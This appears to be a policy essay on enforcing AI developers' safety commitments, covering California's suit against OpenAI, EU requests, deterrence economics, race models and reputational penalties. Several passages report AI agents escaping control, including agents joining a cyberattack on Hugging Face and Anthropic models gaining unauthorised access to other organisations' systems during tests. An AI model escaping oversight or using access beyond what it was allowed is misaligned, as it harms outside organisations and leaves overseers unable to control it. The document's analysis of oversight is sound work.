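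One of the two sets of requests concerned the safety and security of models, including outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission has not named the companies that received these requests, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. The AI Office sent the other set to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks about compliance.

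The safety requests matter more here because they help the AI Office get evidence. It can ask a developer what it tested and who checked the results without first proving a breach. A developer that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer can be fined up to the same maximum as for breaching the main duties. The AI Office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, and companies that build products on a model can file complaints about its provider.

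By early December, the AI Office did not appear to have followed its requests for information with any fines. It had held its powers for only four months, and such requests come before any formal proceedings, so the lack of fines is little evidence of how strict it will be. Mätzler describes its approach before August as very cooperative and sees the requests as a sign that it now expects providers to be ready.

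### California's suit against OpenAI

A state can use consumer protection law to penalise a company for a false assurance about its safety work, even without a special AI law. The assurance can come from a safety framework, a blog post or an interview. But the state must show that what the company told the public was misleading, and evidence that the company was careless is not enough to show this.

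California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November over the July attack on Hugging Face, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Hundreds of AI agents took part in the attack over about two and a half days. Bonta sued less than four months after OpenAI disclosed it, which is quick for a case of this kind, but a judgment could still take years.

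In the complaint, the California Attorney General contrasts OpenAI's public assurances with what the state says happened. OpenAI allegedly told the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, monitored its models robustly, and tested them in environments secure enough to prevent a breakout.

The state alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out or removed safeguards while it trained and experimented with models, and that in the weeks before the attack it ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's computers. OpenAI says it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. If a court accepts that account, it would be hard to reconcile with constant oversight.

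The state also relies on OpenAI's alleged breach of its internal policies. If those policies called for precautions that OpenAI did not take, the state can use them in a deception case as evidence that the company knew its public assurances were wrong. Breaking an internal policy does not necessarily break a public promise, because outsiders may never have seen the policy.

After the attack, OpenAI admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). OpenAI also told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK pointed out in *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* that this figure does not mean 80 cyberattacks. The public knows little about most of the incidents, partly because,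 according to the state, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

### The claims and what the state wants

California makes two legal claims. The first is under the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The allegedly false assurances matter most to this claim. The second is public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. The nuisance claim does not depend on any promise, so it could succeed even if the court found that OpenAI had not misled anyone.

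The state is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two named defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its operating company, OpenAI Group PBC. The total depends almost entirely on how the court counts violations. If it counted 80 losses of control as one violation each, the defendants would owe $400,000 between them. If it counted each person who received a misleading assurance, and there were a million of them, the total would be $5 billion. Both figures are illustrative, and no court has yet chosen a counting method for this case.

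California is also asking for disgorgement, a court order to give up the profit from a violation, and for the return of money or property that OpenAI acquired through unfair competition. Disgorgement may be hard to calculate because much of the alleged misconduct took place while OpenAI was testing models it had not yet sold. The state would have to work out how much the company earned by testing them less carefully, perhaps by reaching the market sooner.

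The court orders may matter more than the money. California wants a court to make OpenAI set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*. Such an order would get the missing safety work done, and OpenAI would risk contempt of court if it skipped that work again. SB 53's penalty clause provides only for a fine.

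### Whether SB 53 plays a part

The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute. Neither the caption nor the introduction mentions SB 53, California's new AI law. A breach of SB 53 could still form part of the first claim, because the Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" practices and lets plaintiffs sue over violations of other statutes. SB 53 also leaves the state's other legal remedies intact, so Bonta does not have to choose between it and them. The omission therefore does not establish that California found SB 53 useless.

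The $2,500 rate comes from the Unfair Competition Law, so the state does not appear to be seeking SB 53's $1 million penalties in this case, at least for now. It may have chosen the older law because SB 53 is limited to catastrophic risk, took effect only in January 2026 and does not provide for disgorgement. Under the older law, the state can challenge a misleading assurance about ordinary hacking without showing a risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage.

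### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He also said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to, but that claim is hard to reconcile with the state's account of the subpoenas.

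The complaint about being singled out has some truth to it. NPR reports that Anthropic and Meta have both said their AI systems hacked into places they should not have. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that Bonta said in September his office was examining Anthropic as well as OpenAI. But the charge of deception depends on what OpenAI told the public about its own tests. Showing that every developer has trouble controlling its agents would not rebut that charge, and neither do the improvements since July, although they may affect which orders a judge considers necessary.

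### Florida and other states

The Florida Attorney General's suit of June 2026 relies on the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act and on common law, the rules that courts have developed through their decisions. Unlike California, Florida wants to hold Altman personally liable for the alleged harm. To succeed, it would have to connect his own decisions to that harm. The threat of personal liability could affect an executive's decision about whether to delay a launch, since a fine on OpenAI would fall mainly on the company and its investors.

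More cases may follow, as several attorneys general have said they are investigating breaches tied to OpenAI's models, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October, but over harm that ChatGPT allegedly caused its users. Those suits could cost OpenAI a lot of money without establishing whether a developer has to pay for skipping a test it promised to run.

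## When skipping a test pays despite the penalty

A developer that skips a promised test is certain to launch earlier and may never be penalised. Economists usually analyse this kind of gamble using Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968), which treats breaking the law as an ordinary choice, made by weighing what the offender expects to gain and lose. By this reasoning, a penalty deters when its size, multiplied by the chance that it is imposed, exceeds the gain from skipping the test. Most penalties in today's AI laws fall far short of this unless the gain is small.

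### Becker's condition

Becker assumed that people commit an offence if they expect to get more from it than from any other use of their time and resources. On this view, offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but differ in what they stand to gain and lose. He had tax evasion, white-collar crime and traffic offences in mind as well as robbery, so it is reasonable to apply the idea to a company.

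Suppose an offence brings in Y, and there is a probability p that a court imposes a punishment that costs the offender f. The offender's expected utility is

p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where U measures how much the offender values a sum of money. A risk-neutral offender cares only about the average outcome, and for that offender the expression shrinks to Y − pf.

For a developer, let G be the extra profit from skipping a test instead of running it, and let F be the penalty. Skipping is then worth G − pF more than complying, so the developer complies if

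p × F > G

The left side is the expected penalty. The condition depends on several premises:

- Executives compare the two options and choose the one with the higher expected value.
- They have a rough idea of p, F and G.
- The loss falls on the people who set the launch date.
- The company can pay the penalty.
- G is the same whatever rivals do.

The condition also treats a dollar paid years from now as equal to a dollar gained today, which makes penalties look more effective than they are.

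### A hypothetical launch

A hypothetical developer with revenue of $30 billion a year has promised a test that takes four weeks. If it skips the test, it launches four weeks earlier and gains $100 million, about 4% of its revenue over four weeks. The probability that it will be fined is 0.2. The fine therefore has to be more than $100 million divided by 0.2, or $500 million, to outweigh the gain.

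| Penalty | Amount | Expected cost if p is 0.2 | Value of p at which it matches the $100 million gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, one violation at the maximum | $1 million | $0.2 million | None, because even a certain fine is too small |
| EU AI Act, maximum of 3% of revenue | $900 million | $180 million | 0.11 |
| California's Unfair Competition Law, 200,000 violations at $2,500 each | $500 million | $100 million | 0.2 |

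The SB 53 fine costs the company 1% of its gain even if the state imposes it every time. For the fines to total $500 million, a court would have to find 500 violations and impose the maximum for each. Under the older consumer protection law, it would have to find 200,000, which is possible if each misled customer counts as a violation but not if each skipped test does.

Only the EU's maximum fine is comfortably large enough to deter the company from skipping the test, and the European Commission can impose less. If the company expected a fine of half the maximum, the expected cost would be $90 million, and skipping the test would pay again.

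The result also depends heavily on G. Suppose launching early wins the company a large group of customers who would otherwise go to a competitor, and this is worth $5 billion, or two months' revenue. The fine would then have to exceed $25 billion, or 83% of the company's annual revenue. The EU's $900 million fine would be too small even if punishment were certain.

Outsiders rarely learn how large G is, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a clue in a reply to a critic, reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* by Zvi Mowshowitz. Amodei wrote that Anthropic first had models of its Mythos class in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. In the meantime, it offered them to a limited set of partners for cyberdefence. He said that a general release would have made much more economic sense,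 and that the company probably gave up a significant part of its several-month lead.

Amodei was defending his company's record, so he had a reason to stress the cost. Mowshowitz thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to act as it did in several of the cases Amodei listed. But if Amodei's account is even roughly right, a developer can lose far more from a delay than a few weeks of extra sales.

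It also shows that a company may wait even when p × F is less than G and the penalty alone is too weak to stop it from skipping a test. At the time, Anthropic faced at most $1 million per violation under any of the new AI laws, yet it held the models back for about four months. Its managers may have cared about the harm, feared for the company's reputation, or worried about an attack being traced to their model.

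### How likely a penalty is

A developer pays a fine only if someone notices the missing work, someone finds evidence of it, and a regulator decides to bring a case and then wins or settles it. If each of these four steps has a two-in-three chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded, p is just under 0.2, so the 0.2 in the example assumes fairly good enforcement. If each has an even chance, p is about 0.06, and the fine needed to offset a $100 million gain rises to $1.6 billion.

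Some of the best evidence on what outsiders can notice comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examined the company's case that its models were unlikely to cause serious harm by acting against its intentions. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it.

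Anthropic did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions during the company's check, so there is no sign that Anthropic abused its veto. The larger obstacle to detecting skipped tests is that the reviewers saw only what the company had written. They could check whether its argument was coherent, but they would have struggled to discover a skipped test that the report did not mention.

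METR had much deeper access for two reviews it published in November. That access included a private version of the risk report and extensive internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but said it was plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

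A finding of "plausible" would not be enough to justify a penalty. Developers tie many of their promises to thresholds like this one, so a regulator often has to prove that a model crossed one before it can prove that the developer owed any extra work. In this case, a specialist reviewer still could not be sure, even with the company's cooperation and private data.

The public sees much less evidence than METR did. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He described this as a tradeoff and thought the company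 had made the right decision.

His reason is serious, because a public account of how to speed up AI research could make the race worse. But the redaction still lowers p. An attorney general can demand the redacted material, but first needs some reason to suspect a breach, and the journalists and watchdog groups who might supply that reason can read only the public version.

Closer access helps reviewers find mistakes. In May, METR (2026) published a review of an earlier Anthropic report, using non-public material that the company supplied. It found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". It also judged the report's evidence too weak to show that the risk was very low, although it agreed with that conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since. The miscount was minor and nobody called it a breach, but a regulator trying to prove a missed deliverable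 would need checks at that level of detail.

Sometimes the company itself does not know what happened. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed some transcripts. Staff found these in August while gathering material to share with METR, and discovered a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

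Anthropic attributes all four incidents to a test environment that was mistakenly connected to the internet, so they do not show that it skipped promised work. But one affected a real outside organisation, and Anthropic took about seven months to find it despite holding all the records. A skipped test leaves fewer traces and has no immediate victim who might complain. The episode also suggests that outside reviewers can raise p without finding anything themselves, because a company that has to hand over its records has to look through them first.

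Executives act on their own estimate of p, which may differ from the true value. No regulator or court is known to have penalised any developer for missed safety work, so an executive who judged by past cases would probably put p well below 0.2.

### Certainty and severity

In Becker's condition, doubling the probability of a penalty has the same effect as doubling its size, but research on crime suggests that people do not respond to the two equally. In *Deterrence*, the criminologist Nagin writes that considerable evidence supports the conventional wisdom that the certainty of punishment deters better than its severity. He concludes more narrowly that the certainty of getting caught deters people, rather than the severity of what follows.

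The National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency, put it more strongly in *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), calling the certainty of being caught "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment". It based the summary on an earlier essay by Nagin, so the two sources are not independent.

Becker knew of this pattern and explained it through attitudes to risk. A 20% chance of a $500 million fine and a 40% chance of a $250 million fine both have an expected cost of $100 million. An offender who likes risk will be deterred more by the 40% chance, because it makes escaping punishment less likely, while one who fears a ruinous loss will be deterred more by the $500 million fine. Becker reasoned that if offenders as a group respond more to the chance of punishment than to its size, they must on balance like risk.

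It is hard to know which description fits an AI developer. Investors who own shares in many companies should be close to risk-neutral about a fine on one of them. Founders with most of their wealth in a single company have more to fear from a huge fine, but people who found AI companies may also like risk more than most. The research covers crime in general and does not measure how AI companies respond. A company with a legal department can study the size of a fine more carefully than a burglar can, so the size may affect its decisions more.

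Certain punishment can't fully make up for a small fine, either. If California caught every skipped test and fined the hypothetical developer $1 million each time, the developer would still keep $99 million. The research is a good reason to spend more on detection, but only where the fine is already large enough to affect the decision.

Becker also showed why a government might be tempted to catch very few offenders and fine them enormous sums instead. If offenders are risk-neutral, this is the cheapest policy, because investigators and courts cost money while a fine only moves money from one party to another. In the example, a state that caught one developer in a hundred would need a fine of over $10 billion. The caps in California and New York rule that out. Even without the caps, Becker noted, judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is very harsh. They might well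 hesitate to impose a $10 billion fine for a skipped test that harmed nobody.

### Who inside the company pays

In Becker's model, the same person gains from the offense and bears the punishment. But in a company, executives choose the launch date and shareholders pay the fine.

This separation is less of a problem if the executives own shares. An executive with 0.1% of the hypothetical company gets 0.1% of the $100 million gain and bears 0.1% of any fine. The gain and the fine shrink by the same factor, so a fine above $500 million still deters the executive.

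Skipping the test can still pay for an executive who receives rewards that the other owners do not share. Suppose that launching on time is also worth $1 million to the executive personally, through a bonus, a promotion or the prestige of beating a rival. Together with a $100,000 share of the company's profit, that brings the executive's gain from skipping the test to $1.1 million. With a 0.1% stake and p still at 0.2, the fine would have to exceed $5.5 billion to outweigh that gain, eleven times the earlier figure.

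A fine can also make executives more cautious than shareholders would like. If a board would dismiss an executive over a $500 million fine, the executive might lose proportionally more than the company. Which effect is stronger depends on pay contracts and on who gets the blame, and companies disclose little about either. A penalty on a named executive would affect that person regardless of how the company assigns pay or blame.

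### Harms too large to pay for

Besides facing a penalty for skipping a test, a developer may have to compensate people if the untested model harms them. This second reason to run the test weakens when the harm is greater than everything the company owns. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) uses the term "judgment proof" for parties that cannot pay in full what a court finds they owe. The problem applies to companies as well as individuals.

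Suppose a developer has $40 billion in assets, and a flaw in its new model could cause $200 billion in damage. Running a promised test would reduce the chance of that disaster from 0.3% to 0.2%, but the delay would cost the developer $100 million. Since the test would prevent $200 million of expected damage, it is worth running.

A developer that had to pay for all the damage it caused, and could afford to, would run the test. But this developer cannot lose more than its $40 billion, so cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth only $40 million to it. It does better by skipping the test, even if victims always sue and always win.

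The result changes if the developer is liable only for negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care. If courts regard the test as part of reasonable care, a developer that runs it owes nothing even if a disaster occurs. Running the test then removes a 0.3% chance of losing $40 billion, which is worth $120 million, so the developer runs it. For this reason, Shavell concluded that when a company cannot pay in full, a negligence rule works better than strict liability, under which the company pays whether or not it was careless. A negligence rule still fails if the company has too few assets, which in this example means less than about $33 billion.

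The advantage of a negligence rule depends on whether a court can tell if the developer ran the test properly, which is again a problem of evidence. A company can also put a risky activity into a subsidiary with few assets, so that even a rich parent company has little to lose.

Today's AI fines are too small to cause this problem, since a company can survive losing 3% of a year's revenue. It would arise with the much larger fines needed to offset a large G. In the hypothetical launch worth $5 billion, with a p of 0.2, the fine had to exceed $25 billion. A developer with only $20 billion would face an expected penalty of at most $4 billion, so no fine would deter it.

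One remedy is to require companies to have enough money or insurance before they start. Shavell (2004) pointed out in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* that governments already do this for drivers and for companies that transport hazardous waste. A party with more to lose may make better decisions about whether to take up a dangerous activity, and may have stronger reasons to reduce its risks if it does.

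### What a rival does to the gain

So far G has been a fixed number, but the value of launching early depends on what competitors do. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) studies this with a mathematical model of a race.

In the model, two developers compete for a prize, B, of 10,000 over an average of 100 rounds. In each round, a developer plays either safe or unsafe. A safe developer pays 1 for precautions and moves at speed 1. An unsafe developer pays nothing and moves at a higher speed, s, usually 1.5 in the paper's examples. The two also divide a market income of 4 in each round, in proportion to their speeds. Whoever finishes first takes the prize, and they share it if they finish together.

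With probability p_r, an unsafe developer has an accident and loses everything it has gained. This probability is separate from p, the probability of a penalty.

If p_r is 0.5, the formulas give a developer these average payoffs per round:

| | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer plays safe | 51 | 0.6 |
| Developer plays unsafe | 76.2 | 38.5 |

Two safe developers get 51 each, and two unsafe ones get only 38.5 each, so both would prefer a race in which everyone is safe. But a developer does better by playing unsafe whatever its rival does. It takes the whole prize if the rival is safe, because it is faster, and it avoids an almost certain loss if the rival is unsafe. Each developer therefore has a reason to play unsafe, and both end up worse off.

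This conflict exists only for a certain range of risks. When the prize is very large, two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones if p_r is above 1 − 1/s, which is about 0.33 when s is 1.5. But developers settle on safety without a penalty only if p_r is above 1 − 1/(3s), or about 0.78. Han and colleagues get the second figure by asking which choice does better on average against a rival who is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Between 0.33 and 0.78, safety is best for the two together, but neither chooses it. Below 0.33, both do better by racing unsafely, even allowing for disasters.

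The paper does not include fines, but the table shows how one would work. A developer gains 25.2 per round by switching to unsafe play when its rival is safe, and 37.9, about 50% more, when its rival is already unsafe.

An expected penalty of 30 per round would therefore keep a developer behaving safely if its rival did too, but not if its rival was cutting corners. Two companies could run their tests for years, then both abandon them after one slipped or a competitor arrived from a country where the penalty did not apply. The expected penalty must exceed 37.9 to keep a developer behaving safely whatever its rival does.

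The clause that lets OpenAI adjust its safety requirements after a careless rival's release is meant for this kind of situation. But the threat to match a careless rival may not keep everyone careful. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper on the same race, found that adding developers who start out safe and then copy whatever their rival did in the previous round did not make the race any safer.

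### Punishing only broken promises

The 2021 paper's main question is whether to punish every developer that plays unsafe, or to let developers choose whether to promise safety and punish only those that break their promise. A promise takes effect only if both developers in a race make one.

Han and colleagues gave developers five possible strategies, which they label with abbreviations. In plainer words, they are:

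- The punisher promises safety and keeps the promise if its rival promises too. It punishes a rival that breaks its promise, and plays unsafe against one that refuses to promise.
- The quiet promiser behaves in the same way but leaves the punishing to others.
- The false promiser promises safety and always plays unsafe.
- The open risk-taker makes no promise and always plays unsafe.
- The independent safe developer makes no promise and always plays safe.

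The researchers imagined a population of 100 developers who meet in pairs and tend to copy whoever is doing better. They calculated how much of the time each strategy would prevail in the long run.

When developers were punished only for breaking promises, open risk-takers prevailed if the risk of disaster was low. Punishers prevailed in the lower part of the range where developers need a push towards safety, and independent safe developers prevailed at high risk. In each case, this was the best result for the developers as a group.

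Nobody punishes open risk-takers, yet they do not take over everywhere, because punishers play safe only against rivals that have promised to do the same. An open risk-taker that meets a punisher therefore races another unsafe developer and does not get the high payoff of outrunning a careful one. To get that payoff, it would have to make a promise and break it, and then it could be punished.

This also explains why Han and colleagues found that false promisers can survive when punishment is weak. A false promise is valuable because it persuades a rival to slow down. In the model, punishment slows both the offender and the punisher. When punishment works well, a false promiser's speed drops from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's drops only from 1 to 0.7, so the punisher stays ahead. When it works badly, each loses 1, so the punisher stops while the false promiser continues at 0.5, and lying can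 still be advantageous.

They also tried having an outside institution, such as the European Union, do the punishing, so that the other developer lost nothing by it. The results were similar. But when the institution reduced the offender's speed by only 0.5, safety improved less in the range where it was needed. A developer that breaks its promise then slows to 1, the same speed as an honest rival, but still saves the cost of the precautions.

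A developer subject only to SB 53 is much like a false promiser under weak punishment. It can publish a demanding framework, benefit from any trust this earns from customers and rivals, and still skip a test when G is large. In the hypothetical launch, the expected cost of skipping the test was $0.2 million.

### Punishing all unsafe conduct

Punishing every unsafe developer can also work. In the 2020 paper, Han and colleagues considered a punishment so heavy that it stops both the offender and the punisher. Neither can then beat the other to the prize, so each type's success depends on how well it does against its own kind. Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones whenever p_r is above 1 − 1/s, so safety prevails across the whole range where it is best for the group.

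At lower risks, the model's developers would all do better by moving fast, but a strong general punishment stops them. The researchers call this over-regulation. To avoid it, a regulator would have to know how dangerous a technology is before deciding whether to punish anyone, and regulators usually don't know that about a new technology. Punishing only broken promises avoids the problem, because developers in a low-risk race can decline to promise.

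That argument counts only the developers' payoffs. In the model, a disaster wipes out the unsafe developer's winnings and costs nobody else anything, so unsafe racing is the best outcome for society when p_r is 0.3. But a real disaster, such as a major cyberattack, would harm other people too. If their losses counted, safety would become the better collective choice at a risk well below 0.33, and general punishment would look less excessive. The case for not punishing developers who openly take risks is therefore much weaker for catastrophic AI risks than for products that mainly endanger their maker's profits.

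Existing laws fall between the two designs. Under SB 53, a large developer must make some promises but can choose how much to promise. The EU imposes legal duties, which comes closer to punishing all unsafe conduct.

These results may not fully apply to fines, because punishment in the model slows a developer down, while a fine takes its money but leaves its lead intact. If most of G comes from being first, slowing a company down may deter it more than a fine would. The nearest legal equivalent to slowing a developer down is the EU's power to restrict an AI model's availability.

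The model also assumes perfect detection. A developer that plays unsafe in one round can expect punishment in the next, without anyone having to search millions of transcripts or settle what a promise meant. With imperfect detection, developers that make false promises would do better than they do in the model.

Han and colleagues did not fit the model to data from AI companies, and a speed advantage of 1.5 may be too high. A developer that skips four weeks of testing in a 26-week release cycle moves only about 1.18 times as fast. At that speed, the range where safety is best for the group but developers do not choose it runs from about 0.15 to 0.72. The range stays wide because the model gives the whole prize to the leader, however small the lead. Real AI companies usually share the market with rivals that launched a few weeks earlier or later, so the temptation to skip a test for a small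 lead is probably weaker than these figures imply.

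## What a damaged reputation costs a developer

A fine of $1 million will not stop a company that gains $100 million by skipping a test. But customers, investors, staff or partners may also leave when they learn that the company broke a promise. The loss they impose is called a reputational penalty. It needs no court order and no law caps it, so it could in principle be much larger than any fine in today's AI laws.

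The penalty from a damaged reputation is close to zero unless each group learns of the breach, cares about it and has an alternative.

| Who imposes the loss | How they do it | What may stop them |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | They cancel, or buy from a rival | Few read system cards, and the rivals may be no more careful |
| Investors | They sell their shares or demand better terms for new money | They may profit from the earlier launch |
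| Staff | They resign or turn down job offers | They may own shares that rise with the launch |
| Partners and governments | They end contracts or refuse new ones | Few companies can supply the best models |

A powerful customer may also punish a developer for being too careful. The Pentagon banned Anthropic, which wanted limits on how the military used its models, after the two disagreed over AI safety, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

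### Share prices after UK fines

Investors are the easiest group to study, because a listed company's share price moves within days of bad news. A fall in the price also reflects investors' guesses about how many customers and employees the company will lose. Economists usually subtract the fine and any compensation from the fall in the company's market value and treat the rest as the reputational loss.

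Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, did this for firms punished by the UK's financial regulator or the London Stock Exchange between 2001 and early 2011. In the United States, news of an investigation can come out over years and investors often sue afterwards, so it is hard to tell what moved the share price. The UK authorities normally said nothing until they had finished a case, then announced the misconduct and the fine together. Investors almost never sued.

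The researchers started with 341 cases and kept the 83 that involved listed companies. They dropped cases where the news had leaked, the amount of compensation was unclear or something else might have moved the share price, which left 40. For each case, they compared the share's return over three days with the return expected from its usual relationship to the market.

On average, the firms lost 1.68% of their market value. Fines accounted for 0.15% and compensation for 0.12%, leaving a reputational loss of 1.41%. That loss was about nine times the fines and about five times the fines and compensation combined.

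The loss depended on whom the firm had wronged. In 26 cases the firm had wronged its own customers or investors, for instance by selling people unsuitable mortgage policies or announcing important news late. These firms suffered a reputational loss of 2.31%. In the other 14 cases, the firm had harmed people it did not trade with, for instance by breaking rules against money laundering. Those firms had no measurable reputational loss, although their fines were slightly larger relative to their value. Fourteen cases is a small sample, but Armour and colleagues still found no loss where the victims were outsiders when they put back the cases they had dropped.

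They also found no link between the size of the fine and the size of the reputational loss. So the $1 million cap on the fine in California's SB 53 need not limit what a proven breach costs the company. Suppose the hypothetical developer with revenue of $30 billion is worth $500 billion. A 2.31% loss in value would cost its shareholders about $11.6 billion. If the chance of a proven breach is 0.2, the expected loss is $2.3 billion, which is far more than a $100 million gain from an early launch but less than a $5 billion gain.

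This estimate is probably too high for a company of that size. The average firm in the UK sample was worth about £24 billion, and larger firms tended to lose a smaller percentage. But even a tenth of the loss would be more than the $100 million gain, before allowing for the chance of getting caught. If the victims were outsiders, however, the UK results suggest a reputational loss of about zero.

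### What polluters lose

Pollution mostly harms people who have no dealings with the polluter. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that US companies lost market value when they broke environmental laws, but that the losses were similar in size to the legal penalties. Companies with larger legal penalties lost more value.

According to a summary by the investment firm Mirova, also titled *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, the researchers collected 478 violations from 1980 to 2000 and measured share returns over two days around the first press report. Shares fell by an average of 1.69% when that report was of an allegation and 1.58% when it was of formal charges. In the 148 cases with a known penalty, legal costs averaged 2.26% of the company's value, but shares fell by only 0.62%. When the researchers left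 out cases that became public only at settlement, about a fifth of the fall appeared to come from lost reputation, but they could not distinguish that amount from zero.

These data are old, and public attention to pollution has grown since 2000. But when Brady, Evans and Wehrly repeated the analysis with newer cases in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (2019), they again found no significant reputational loss on average. Share prices also fell less than in the older cases.

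### Why customers punish more than bystanders

A customer who has been cheated learns something about how the company will treat them next time, and may leave or stay only at a lower price. A family living downstream from a polluting factory has no purchases to withdraw. The factory's customers may disapprove of the pollution, but they still get the same product at the same price, so it gives them no selfish reason to leave.

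Very large and visible harms can be exceptions. After the 2010 BP oil spill, which killed 11 workers, the company's sales and margins fell significantly for some weeks, according to research cited in a draft of *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2017). But if a skipped test becomes public at all, there are usually no images of harm like those of the oil slick.

Skipping an AI test can wrong customers or outsiders, depending on what the test is for. A developer puts its own customers at risk if it doesn't check whether its model lies to users or leaks their data. But most of the people at risk are strangers if the skipped test is for whether the model can help someone build a biological weapon or attack other companies' computers. Safety frameworks mainly cover dangers to strangers, so customers and investors have the least to gain from punishing a company for skipping the tests in them.

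Customers could die in a pandemic too, but switching to a more careful developer would hardly protect them, because the careless developer's model would still be available. Each customer who left would give up a product they preferred for a tiny reduction in a risk that everyone shares.

A developer that lies about a safety test can wrong its customers even if the flaws the test looks for could only hurt other people. A business that buys a model because of the tests in its system card has been misled if the developer skipped them. The business might not care much about those particular tests, but it has learned that it can't rely on the developer's other assurances.

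In a column for VoxEU, Armour and colleagues concluded that regulators should impose much larger penalties when the victims are outsiders, since the market imposes so little. But SB 53 sets a maximum fine that is tiny for a large company, even though it deals with catastrophic risks, which fall largely on outsiders. The pollution research suggests that a small fine for violating SB 53 would lower a company's share price only slightly.

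### Naming unsafe workplaces

Staff may be a better source of pressure than customers. The best evidence comes from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). In 2009 it began issuing a press release whenever an inspection led to a fine above a cutoff of $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the rest. Companies just above the cutoff were much more likely to get bad publicity than otherwise similar companies just below it.

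Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this cutoff to study what happened at other workplaces. The Sanford School of Public Policy, where he works, reports that a press release led to 73% fewer violations at workplaces in the same industry within 5 kilometres. The effect was weaker further away but still present at 50 kilometres, and fewer workers were injured or killed. Johnson estimated that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to get the same improvement. His 2017 draft put the number at 40 or more, so the figure depends a lot on the method. Even 40 inspections, though, cost far more than a press release.

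This is general deterrence, because the workplaces that improved were not the ones OSHA had named. Johnson's draft gives evidence about why they improved, since compliance rose substantially in areas with strong unions and not at all where unions were weak. In slides for a talk also titled *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2022) added that the effects were larger in places with robust local newspapers. Workers there were more likely to hear about the violations, and unions gave them the power to demand improvements.

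Other groups, such as customers, may have mattered too. Starbucks stopped buying from a flavouring manufacturer a week after OSHA publicised violations there. OSHA's former director told Johnson that company lawyers had said their clients worried more about a press release than a fine.

Another possible explanation is that the press releases simply reminded managers that OSHA inspects workplaces and fines them. The difference between areas with strong and weak unions counts against this but does not rule it out, because employees can trigger an inspection by complaining to OSHA, and managers may expect more complaints where unions are strong.

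AI researchers have some of the same power even without a union, because rival developers are eager to hire them. They may also learn of a skipped test long before the public does. But the unsafe workplaces endangered the workers themselves, while an AI researcher who resigns over a skipped test is mostly protecting other people. Delaying a launch for a month also costs a developer far more than installing a guardrail costs a factory.

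When Jan Leike left OpenAI, the company lost a senior researcher, but his superalignment team still didn't get the computing power it had been promised.

### How watchdogs grade AI developers

OSHA could name a company because its inspectors had visited the site and found specific violations. No inspectors routinely check whether AI developers ran the tests they promised. Instead, several nonprofits and one startup publish grades for developers, using evidence that ranges from the companies' own documents to tests of their models.

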